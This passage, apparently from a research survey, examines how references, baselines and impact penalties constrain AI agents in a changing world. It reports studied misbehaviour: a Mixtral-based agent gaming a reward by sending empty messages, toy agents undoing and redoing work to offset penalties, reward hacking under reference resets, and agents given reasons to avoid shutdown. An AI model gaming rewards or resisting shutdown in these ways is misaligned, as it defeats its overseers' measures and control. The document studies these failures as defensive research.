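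Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that there will always be another unprecedented event to come, and that it needn't be much more complicated than the earlier ones. As time t passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For instance, log₂ log₂ t rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 as t goes from a million to a trillion, and the complexity eventually grows more slowly than that. The proof relies only on the passing of time. "Step one trillion" is a short description of a moment that hasn't happened yet, and there are always later moments with short descriptions.

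The agent might have to wait a very long time for such an event, since the proposition sets no limit on the wait. But an agent that imitates people in the meantime uses up none of its allowed divergence, so it could use all of it when the event comes. Cohen and colleagues compare the situation to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Rapid social change would probably bring such events sooner. This is an inference from the theorem, which covers how simple an event is but not the pace of change. The first month in which no human salesperson answers a request and the first supplier with no employees are both simple to describe. Suppose people's responses to an event take six months to reach the reference. The agent would then face conditions the reference does not yet reflect about a tenth of the time if such events happened every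 five years, and all the time if they happened every two months.

Social changes may also matter more to real models than the trivial novelties that are enough for the proof. The first day of a new year is a date that has never occurred before, but it gives a language model no reason to predict strange behaviour from buyers. Once all of a buyer's suppliers have switched to AI agents, the buyer might behave differently, so a good model's predictions should be less confident. That uncertainty leaves room for harmful actions as well as sensible ones. However, a neural network that has learned what people generally avoid could apply this to new situations better than the ideal imitator, which has to allow for every possible exception.

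### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for part of this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, using the version trained only to predict text. Mixtral served as the base policy and also played a student in a written conversation, with the agent as the teacher. A program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

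The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty, but it was either too weak to restrain a successful strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They replaced it with a hard limit on KL divergence over the whole conversation, training some agents with a limit of 10 nats and others with 20.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the program rated as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit. It used most of its budget on the first few messages. After that, Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't do this completely, but it used nearly the whole budget trying and partly succeeded.

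The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the winner of each comparison and how often it won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy and 10-nat agent | Base policy, 84.7% | Base policy, 71.0% |
| Base policy and 20-nat agent | Base policy, 88.7% | Base policy, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

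Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the budget the same lowered the divergence per token. But empty messages stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving like its base policy.

Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behaviour is further from that of real people than from that of the model of them.

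The experiment does not test the central part of the theorem. Nothing unprecedented happened in the conversations, and the agent's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to reward, whereas the behaviour in the theorem is simple to describe because it maximises reward. The harm was also mild, since the teacher was only rude. The study was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. It does show that a real model can be slow to rule out a simple pattern, and that training can find the pattern.

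### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

One response is to stop rewarding the agent and use the imitator alone. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. Their position is consistent with the theorem. An imitator that gives a disastrous act a one-in-a-billion chance will commit it about once in a billion tries, whereas an optimising agent may seek it out. But a pure imitator of the refrigeration company's buyers would still ask for 5% off and pay $102.60, and it would be no better at buying than they were.

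*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the person it imitates is to take each action. It keeps a set of hypotheses about that person and drops any whose weight is less than a small fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the more likely ones. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

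Suppose a supplier offers 3% off for passing on rival bids, and three hypotheses remain about how a buyer would respond. Under these hypotheses, the chance of refusing is 95%, 90% and 60%, and the chance of accepting is 5%, 10% and 40%. The imitator refuses 60% of the time, accepts 5% of the time, and asks a buyer the remaining 35%. If a fourth hypothesis predicts that buyers never accept such offers, the imitator stops accepting them on its own and asks 40% of the time.

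The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis remaining in the set. If its starting weight is w, the probability that it stays forever is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% when w is one in a million and α is one in a billion. While it remains, the lowest probability that the set's hypotheses give any action can't exceed the true probability. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy within 20 nats of the imitator is also within 20 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the switch to the pessimistic imitator as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They recommend it as a base policy because it removes the loophole in Theorem 1.

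The proofs allow for a changing world and for a person whose habits depend on everything that has happened so far. A new kind of event leads the hypotheses to make different predictions, so the imitator asks the person what to do. The outcome is less clear when a familiar action has a new effect. An ideal imitator would consider the whole history, including the rise in what the company pays, and its hypotheses might make different predictions about whether buyers would keep requesting 5% off. A practical imitator that saw only the current quote would find nothing unusual and wouldn't ask the person.

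The imitator asks less often as it learns. If θ is its probability of asking at each step and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

This limit is finite, so the imitator must eventually ask less often. But with the same w and α and two possible actions, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any company will exist.

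A small simulation gave a far better result than the bound. An imitator with about half a million hypotheses learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. The clients' tastes never changed, and they would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match them. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. In most steps, no client wanted a restaurant, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

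Nobody can yet run such an imitator at a useful scale, because it would have to weigh an enormous number of hypotheses about people. Those hypotheses must also include the true one, and any computer model of a person is likely to be somewhat wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses. But they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same stale records could easily make the same mistake.

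### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that developers can run today if the models report the probabilities of their outputs. The method uses k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm samples an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it declines to answer.

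Suppose three models advise on how to pay an unfamiliar supplier, and s is 2. Someone has tampered with one model, which recommends paying in advance 30% of the time. The other two recommend it 0.2% and 0.1% of the time. Picking a model at random would produce that recommendation about 10% of the time. Consensus sampling accepts it only 1.5% of the times it comes up. With three tries, the algorithm recommends paying in advance about 0.18% of the time and declines to answer 0.3% of the time.

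Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Like the quantilizer's bound, this limit is a multiple of a reference risk, so it rises with that risk. The method protects against a minority of bad models, but it gives no protection if all three models learned from records in which paying in advance was harmless, because they would all recommend it.

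The models also have to overlap, that is, give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers, in which case the algorithm mostly declines. In new situations their predictions would probably diverge more, so it would decline more often. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over many interactions, such as the company's growing dependence on one supplier.

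### How often would the agent have to ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid any irreparable mistake and can ask a mentor for help, but need not weigh every hypothesis. They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks at an ever lower rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

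The agent can do better under two main conditions. The mentor's way of choosing must be simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation must work nearly as well in similar ones. The agent then follows earlier advice in familiar cases and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Over time, the total added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor grows more slowly than the number of decisions T, so the average shortfall approaches zero. But if the agent needs n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the average shortfall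 after a million decisions is at most 3% of the reward at stake in each decision if n is 1, and at most 53% if n is 10. A supplier's offer takes many more than ten numbers to describe, so the guarantee could take a very long time to become useful.

The 2024 result also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, but a sensible buyer would respond differently to the same quote in 2022 and 2026. The designer could include the date in the description of each situation so that one policy could cover both years. But new situations would then become less and less like the old ones, so the agent would never stop needing to ask the mentor for advice. If the company meets 50 kinds of situation and advice stays good for two years, the agent has to ask about 25 questions a year, or 600 if advice stays good for only a month.

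Each question also needs someone available to answer it, and that person's judgment may no longer be reliable. The agent must have time to wait for the answer, too. A buyer is unlikely to read and consider an offer within the forty seconds before it expires. Letting a 3% discount lapse does little harm, but if the suppliers' agents put the same deadline on the last compressors in stock, the company could lose a month's production because its agent waited for a reply.

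## Should an agent be compared with the world as it was, or as it would be without it?

A designer can also limit the agent's effects rather than its conduct. The purchasing agent could then answer a forty-second offer in any way, provided it disturbed prices, stocks and suppliers very little. To measure the disturbance, the designer has to choose a baseline state of the world against which to compare the agent's effects.

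Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the disturbance from the agent's reward. At step t the agent receives

r − β × d(s(t); b(t))

where r is the reward for the task, s(t) is the actual state, b(t) is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how much that distance costs. Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step while everything else carries on. The usual choices of baseline are then

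starting state: b(t) = s(0)

inaction: b(t) = N(N(…N(s(0))…)), with N applied t times

stepwise inaction: b(t) = N(s(t − 1))

Suppose compressors cost $100 on the day the purchasing agent starts work. Suppliers' rising costs add $1 a day to the price and the agent's heavy buying adds another $0.50, so after ten days a compressor costs $115.

| Baseline | Baseline price on day 10 | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
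| Starting state | $100.00 | $15.00 |
| Inaction | $110.00 | $5.00 |
| Stepwise inaction | $114.50 | $0.50 |

The agent's buying caused $5 of the rise, which is the amount measured with the inaction baseline. Measuring from the starting state also includes the rise caused by the suppliers' costs, and the stepwise baseline includes only the effect of the last day's buying.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that each choice also depends on an assumption about how the world came to suit people. Designers who use a starting-state baseline assume that the world already suited people when the agent arrived. With an inaction baseline, they assume that the processes then under way would have made it suit people. With a stepwise baseline, they assume that those processes keep adjusting the world to suit people in response to what the agent does.

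### Saving the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues built a toy world to show what is wrong with using the starting state as the comparison. The agent moves around a small grid that represents a restaurant. After each move, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square closer to a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt.

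One of their measures of deviation, relative reachability, is the average over all states x of

max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there from s, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty therefore grows as the agent loses options that it would have had in the baseline state. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer bring about any state that contains the sushi. All those states were reachable at the start, so the agent does better by taking the dish away.

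On a scale where 1 means leaving the sushi alone and 0 means removing it, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, it scored 0, so the penalty caused the kind of side effect it was meant to prevent. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too. The agent also left the sushi alone when the starting-state baseline was combined with a cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. But the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so this penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect its choice.

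Krakovna and colleagues call removing the sushi "interference". In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) define the incentive to interfere by setting the task reward to zero, so that only the safety term remains. The incentive exists if any policy then earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing. Their own safety term rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach, but gives no credit for a task that would have become impossible under the default policy. They prove that this removes the incentive in worlds without chance events.

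In a world that AI is changing, an agent with a starting-state baseline could go wrong in both of these ways. If the baseline includes the list of active suppliers on the agent's first day, the agent could keep a failing supplier in business with orders nobody needs, or resist the company's own decision to replace it. The incentive grows with the pace of change. If suppliers' costs rose by $10 a day instead of $1, those increases would account for $100 of a $105 deviation. Once the old market has gone for good, the penalty for failing to return to it may be the same whatever the agent does.

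### Doing the work and then undoing it

Comparing the agent with a world that lacks it avoids this problem. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine that the signal that turns an AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They compare the probable futures with and without the signal arriving. The comparison covers millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could seize much power without disturbing some of them.

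They admit in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. They think designers can get around this, but commercial systems raise a similar difficulty. If the refrigeration company had never deployed its purchasing agent, it might well have bought a competitor's. The worlds with and without the agent would then differ very little, and the agent would appear to have almost no impact even if agents of its kind were transforming the market.

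With the inaction baseline, an agent is also penalized repeatedly for the same effect. If the purchasing agent stopped buying on day ten and the price stayed $5 too high, it would be penalized for that $5 every day until the price came down. Here the incentive to undo the effect is useful. But in another of Krakovna and colleagues' toy worlds, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

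Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that undoing an old change can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a contract with a new supplier, which hires thirty people to fulfil it. Cancelling the contract would bring the world closer to how it would be without the agent, but the supplier would be worse off than if the agent had never contacted it. As more people and systems adapt to an agent, the world without the agent becomes a worse guide to what it should restore.

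In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested rewarding the agent in every state where its task remains done, so that it would lose the reward if it broke the vase. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore the harm in those states. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

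### Forgetting everything but the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to stop offsetting. They judge the agent by a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

summed over those goals, where Q is how well the agent could go on to achieve a goal after acting or after doing nothing. Each effect costs the agent once, when it acts. After the agent has taken the vase off the belt, an intact vase is part of the next baseline, so putting it back gains nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, no penalty with this baseline led to offsetting. Researchers still choose it, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), partly because an agent that does nothing then pays no penalty.

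But this comparison leaves out the effects of the agent's past actions. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the comparison doesn't count the damage when the vase lands. Designers deal with this by simulating what follows if the agent acts once and then does nothing, so that the broken vase counts against the drop.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows that this is not always enough. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore again recommends the inaction baseline that starts from the beginning.

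Small effects can also build up. Suppose an agent may not move a price by more than 0.1% in a day, and it raises the price by 0.05% of its original level every day. After 1,000 days the price is 50% higher, though the agent has never exceeded the daily limit. Under an inaction baseline, the agent would exceed 0.1% on the third day.

Other people's responses to the agent drop out of the comparison in the same way. When suppliers learned to open at $108 because the purchasing agent always asked for 5% off, $108 became the starting point for the next step. Turner and colleagues meant the baseline to allow for such responses, which is sensible if people are adjusting to the agent in ways that suit them, but less so if they are defending themselves against it or if the responses come from other AI systems. A simulation could penalize the agent for these responses only if it predicted them before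 they happened.

### A thousand small effects

The inaction baseline records one agent's effects but treats everything other AI systems do as background. Suppose 1,000 companies each deploy a purchasing agent. Each agent raises the price of compressors by 0.05% of its original level, and each must keep its effect below 0.1%. If the effects add, the price rises by 50%, from $100 to $150. (If each agent instead raised whatever price the others had left, the total would be about 65%.) Removing any one agent would lower the price only to $149.95, because the other 999 would still be buying, so every agent is within its limit.

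A starting-state baseline would attribute the whole $50 increase to each agent, even though no agent acting alone could return the price to its starting level. Lowering each agent's limit to 0.0001% would keep the total at 0.1%, but an agent with that limit could hardly buy anything, and the right limit depends on how many other agents there are, which no single company knows. In a real market, the agents' effects may not simply add up, since higher prices could bring in new suppliers. The effects could also reinforce one another if agents treat a rising price as a reason to buy early.

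In Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, the harm is of this collective kind. Warehouse robots that cause no trouble alone can block a narrow corridor when several of them carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor works out a joint penalty P for what the robots do together. If P exceeds a tolerance, the monitor divides it among them. The robots then plan again, still putting their tasks first. Robot i's share is proportional to

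½ [P(max) + P − P(i)]

This formula leaves out a tiny constant. P(max) is the largest possible penalty, and P(i) is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved by changing only what it alone controls. In tests in simulation and with real robots, changing the behaviour of only some of the robots reduced the side effects.

The formula can assign a penalty even when no single robot makes a difference. Suppose the penalty is 10 whenever two or more robots carry large shelves, and three of them do. Removing any one shelf leaves the corridor blocked, so comparing outcomes with and without each robot shows no difference. The formula still divides the full 10 points among the robots. But if a fourth robot is carrying a small box, P(i) is 10 for that robot as well, so all four receive 2.5 points each and the harmless robot is penalized as much as the others.

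For the 1,000 purchasing agents, the formula would give each a share of 0.05%, which equals the agent's own effect and is still within its limit. The monitor would catch the problem only because it compares the total effect with its tolerance. A warehouse owner can install such a monitor and define what counts as harm, but a thousand competing companies have no common owner, so a regulator or the marketplace would have to do this for them.

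Rustagi and Saisubramanian note that most research on side effects assumes a single agent or treats other agents as part of the environment. More recent work on groups of agents tends to have other aims. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, replaces one agent's action with several alternatives, holds the other agents' actions at that moment fixed, and predicts how much their futures would differ. It uses the result to teach agents to coordinate. If used to limit harm, this measure would have the same weakness as the inaction baseline, because it changes only one agent's action at a time.

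The choice of background also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure an agent's results against the baseline value B, which is how well things would go from now on if nobody deployed the agent. They also define an orthogonal value O, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world rearranged at random. A result V is catastrophic to degree η if

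V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B

At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than a random world. In an example on a small grid, O is 0 and B is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state people have already created and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make.

Now suppose other AI systems would make things worse by as much as people would have improved them. The second part becomes −3.7 and B falls to 0.4. An agent whose result is worth 3 would have been catastrophic to degree 0.6 against the old baseline, but it counts as beneficial against the new one. That is fair if the question is whether to deploy this agent, because things would be worse without it. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its own agent by pointing to the damage that the others are expected to do.

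### A world without any AI

A designer could capture the combined effect by comparing the present with a world in which nobody had deployed AI, but nobody has observed such a world since AI came into wide use. Hubarava and Ineichen's projection of the earlier trend in scientific prose estimates a small part of it. The projection holds only if that trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can confirm from later abstracts.

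The refrigeration company could extend its 2019 to 2022 prices in the same way. If its estimate of the yearly trend is off by two percentage points, the baseline will be off by about eight points after four years and twenty after ten. New data won't correct the error, because every new price includes the effects of AI.

A company can study the world without its own agent by switching the agent off on randomly chosen days. But if prices vary by 5% from day to day for other reasons, it would have to average about 10,000 days to make the sampling error as small as the agent's 0.05% effect. The combined effect of 50% would be easy to see, but there are no days without AI to compare.

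Even a perfect estimate of the world without AI might be a poor reference, because a penalty for departing from that world would count cheaper medicines as a deviation along with more expensive compressors. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection to impact penalties in general. Such penalties would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

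Both inaction baselines depend on what it means for the agent to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Measuring inaction from the agent's start doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) warns that an agent with a stepwise baseline might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

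Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. The baseline is meant to separate what the agent caused from what it didn't, so a bad default doesn't count as the agent's side effect. This is reasonable as an account of responsibility, but the penalty can still miss damage the agent does cause. In their 2018 paper, they give the example of a car on a winding road that would crash at any moment without steering. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee spills in the baseline too. Similarly, if the company's factory would stop without the purchasing agent's orders, a year's supply of shoddy compressors may look like a small disturbance by comparison.

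The problem is likely to grow as organisations come to depend on AI. If an agent does nothing in its first week, a human buyer might place the order instead. After two years the buyers may have left, and if the agent does nothing, nobody orders anything.

Another reply is to choose a better default than doing nothing. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they say such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty but lets the designer assign a baseline action to every state. This could be the action that does the least harm by some known measure, or the one whose evaluations vary least across a group of overseers. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally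 happen, and comparing the agent with that.

These defaults deal with the crash, but whoever sets them has to know what normally happens or what is least harmful. The obvious source is a record of what people used to do. The refrigeration company might sensibly default to repeating the last standing order that a human buyer approved. If that order dates from 2022, it could commit the company to a supplier that has since replaced its staff with AI agents and opens every quote at $108.

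## Can the reference be updated and still restrain the agent?

A standing order from 2022 is a poor default in 2026, so an obvious remedy is to update the reference. Developers of language models already do something similar during training, called a reference reset. They replace the base policy with a recent copy of the agent they are training, then penalise the agent for departing from that copy. This keeps the reference close to the agent, but not necessarily to the world, because a copy of the purchasing agent reflects whatever the agent has learned to do. New human records would show what people do now.

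### Why the old penalty gets in the way

The reward for a task usually has a ceiling, such as one point for a correct answer, but the KL penalty keeps growing as the agent moves away from the base policy. For a reward r, a reference ρ and a penalty weight β, the policy that strikes the best balance is

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp[r(a)/β]

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Once the agent reaches this policy, the added penalty outweighs any further gain in reward. *FABSVer* (2026) describes this slowdown in models trained to solve mathematical problems. Late in training, the reward rose slowly and the divergence barely rose. For a given reference, the divergence sets an upper bound on the reward, so when the divergence stops growing, the reward soon has to stop too. Resetting the reference returns the divergence to zero and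 lets the agent diverge by the same amount again.

Updating the reference can also let the agent reinforce a mistake. Suppose suppliers offer a discount for payment in advance, and the purchasing agent's score counts the discount but not the risk. Paying in advance then earns 0.2 points too many. The human buyers paid unfamiliar suppliers in advance 1% of the time. If β is 0.1, each round of training multiplies the odds of doing so by exp(2), or about 7.4, and these increases compound because the company resets the reference after every round.

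| Round | Agent pays in advance | Divergence from latest reference | Divergence from human buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The company never penalises a divergence of more than half a unit. With a fixed reference, the agent would have stayed at 7%. Ackermann and colleagues show that, if each round runs until the agent reaches its best policy, k rounds have the same result as one round with a penalty k times weaker. After four rounds, a company that chose a β of 0.1 has in effect applied a β of 0.025.

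### What resets did in experiments

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA used resets to train a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for much longer than usual. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions, all of which a program could mark. They had noticed that the KL term increasingly dominated training and that the model's updates shrank. When scores on a validation set fell or levelled off, rather than on a fixed schedule, they copied the current model into the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of recent updates.

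When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of programming contests dropped sharply, but with a reset, the scores kept improving. By the end of eight runs, the model had gained 14.7 points on mathematics over its starting version, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because between runs the researchers also added data, penalised answers that never ended and sampled more attempts per problem. Part of the gain on puzzles also came from learning to put answers in the required format.

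Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect of resets better. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. A smaller reward model, trained on the large one's judgments, supplied the reward. The large model then scored the summaries, so an agent that had merely exploited flaws in the small one would do badly. They reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the large model preferred to those in the dataset.

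| Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets must do more than weaken the penalty, because they worked better than either a penalty that was weaker from the start or one that the researchers weakened on the same schedule as the resets. They think the benefit comes from the end of each round, when training settles on policies whose score barely changes if the model's parameters change slightly. The small reward model agreed better with the large one for these policies, so the next round began where the reward was more reliable.

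Resets helped less when the same team trained models to follow general instructions. The largest model won 49.2% of its comparisons when trained with resets and 52.8% when trained with a fixed reference. The researchers also ran the whole procedure three times for a mid-sized model, and resets beat the fixed reference only in the run with the most accurate reward model. This suggests that resets may work poorly in a changing world, where a reward model fitted to old judgments is likely to become less accurate.

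A moving reference can also limit how fast a model changes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reward models for reaching correct answers in fewer words. A model under this pressure might abruptly learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they penalise its distance from a copy of itself that they refresh at regular intervals. One model's answers to school mathematics problems were 22% shorter than those of the same model trained without the pressure for brevity, with no loss of accuracy. But this comparison didn't test the moving reference itself.

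All these experiments measured performance or reward hacking on tasks that stayed the same, so none tested whether a reset keeps an agent safe while the world changes.

### How small steps add up

The drift in the payment example follows a general pattern. If two normal distributions both have a variance of 1 and their means are m apart, the KL divergence between them is m²/2. A budget of 0.5 therefore lets the agent move one standard deviation from its reference. If the agent uses the whole budget in the same direction before each of ten resets, it ends up ten standard deviations from where it began. Its divergence from the original reference is then 10²/2, or 50, a hundred times the budget. The original reference would produce a value as extreme as the agent's new mean about once in 10²³ tries.

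Random steps would do less damage. If the agent were equally likely to move in either direction at each step, its average divergence after ten steps would be 5. But a flaw in the reward pushes the agent in the same direction every round, as the overrated discount did.

Quantilizers have the same weakness if the company replaces its file of purchases with the agent's own. With q at 0.1, the agent copies the best-scoring 200 of the original 2,000 purchases in the first year. In the second year, the file holds only copies of those 200, and the agent picks from the best 20. In the third, it picks from the best two. Two of the 2,000 purchases in the earlier example ended in fraud, and if those two look cheapest, the agent now copies only them. Each year's cost is at most ten times the previous year's, as the quantilizer's bound guarantees, but over the three years the cost rises a thousandfold.

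The marine biologist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this in 1995, having noticed it in how fisheries biologists assessed the abundance of fish. He later explained in The Solutions Journal that every generation takes the world it first sees as its baseline and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations. If each of four generations accepts the loss of 30% of the fish it started with, only 24% of the original stock remains, though nobody has seen a fall of more than 30%. Unlike those biologists, developers can store the original model and measure every later version against it.

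*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, also recommends keeping the original model as the reference. It describes runs in which the reward climbs steadily while performance on a separate test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. The warning sign is rising divergence from the frozen base model. Refreshing the reference changes what the divergence measures and weakens the tie to the base model, so the guide recommends raising β or stopping sooner instead. It suggests a β of at least 0.001, ten times what Liu and colleagues used.

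But a fixed reference can also stop an agent from learning something good. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies references that give a desirable response almost no probability. The agent rarely tries the response, so it rarely discovers the reward, and when it does try, the penalty for departing from the reference can exceed the reward. The paper's examples are small models that lost rare behaviours while learning to imitate larger ones, but a stale reference could have the same effect on any response that people adopted only recently.

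Suppose buyers now answer forty-second offers by demanding a written quote, and the old base policy gives that reply a chance of one in a million. With β at 0.1, an agent that always replied this way would incur a penalty of 1.4 points each time. Resetting the reference to a copy of the agent removes the penalty only if the agent already gives this reply, because the copy only does what the agent does. Updating the reference with new records of what buyers do would add the reply directly.

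### How far behind is an updated reference?

New records take time to collect and check, so even an updated reference lags behind the world. The lag is the rate of change multiplied by the delay in updating. Suppose every month another 1% of the buyers' recorded responses stop having their old effect, and people take six months to review new records. When the new reference goes into use, 6% of its responses are already out of date. If the rate of change quadruples and the review still takes six months, 24% are out of date. To get back to 6%, the reviewers would have to finish in about six weeks.

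The reference also keeps ageing while the agent uses it. If each review begins when the last one ends, a reference stays in use for six months, and by the end 48% of its responses no longer work. With more staff, the company could start a new review every month, which would keep the reference between six and seven months behind.

Software can change much faster than that. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code as programmers type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers take one and a half to two hours to release a model, collect users' reactions and train the next version. A supplier's quoting agent updated on that schedule would go through more than 2,000 versions during a six-month review. Most would differ little from the version before, but by the end the reviewers would be checking responses to an agent that nobody had used for months.

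### Choosing how far back to look

A designer who updates the reference from records also has to decide how many old records to keep. The earlier calculation, which weighed lag against noise, assumed that the designer knew how fast the world was changing. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for predicting a range that contains the true outcome 90% of the time, without knowing the speed of change. The method calculates a range from each possible window of recent data, then tests that range on the shorter windows inside the original one. If a range based on five years of data covers only 70% of last month's outcomes, and chance can't explain the shortfall, the older data are probably misleading. The method picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated staleness and noise.

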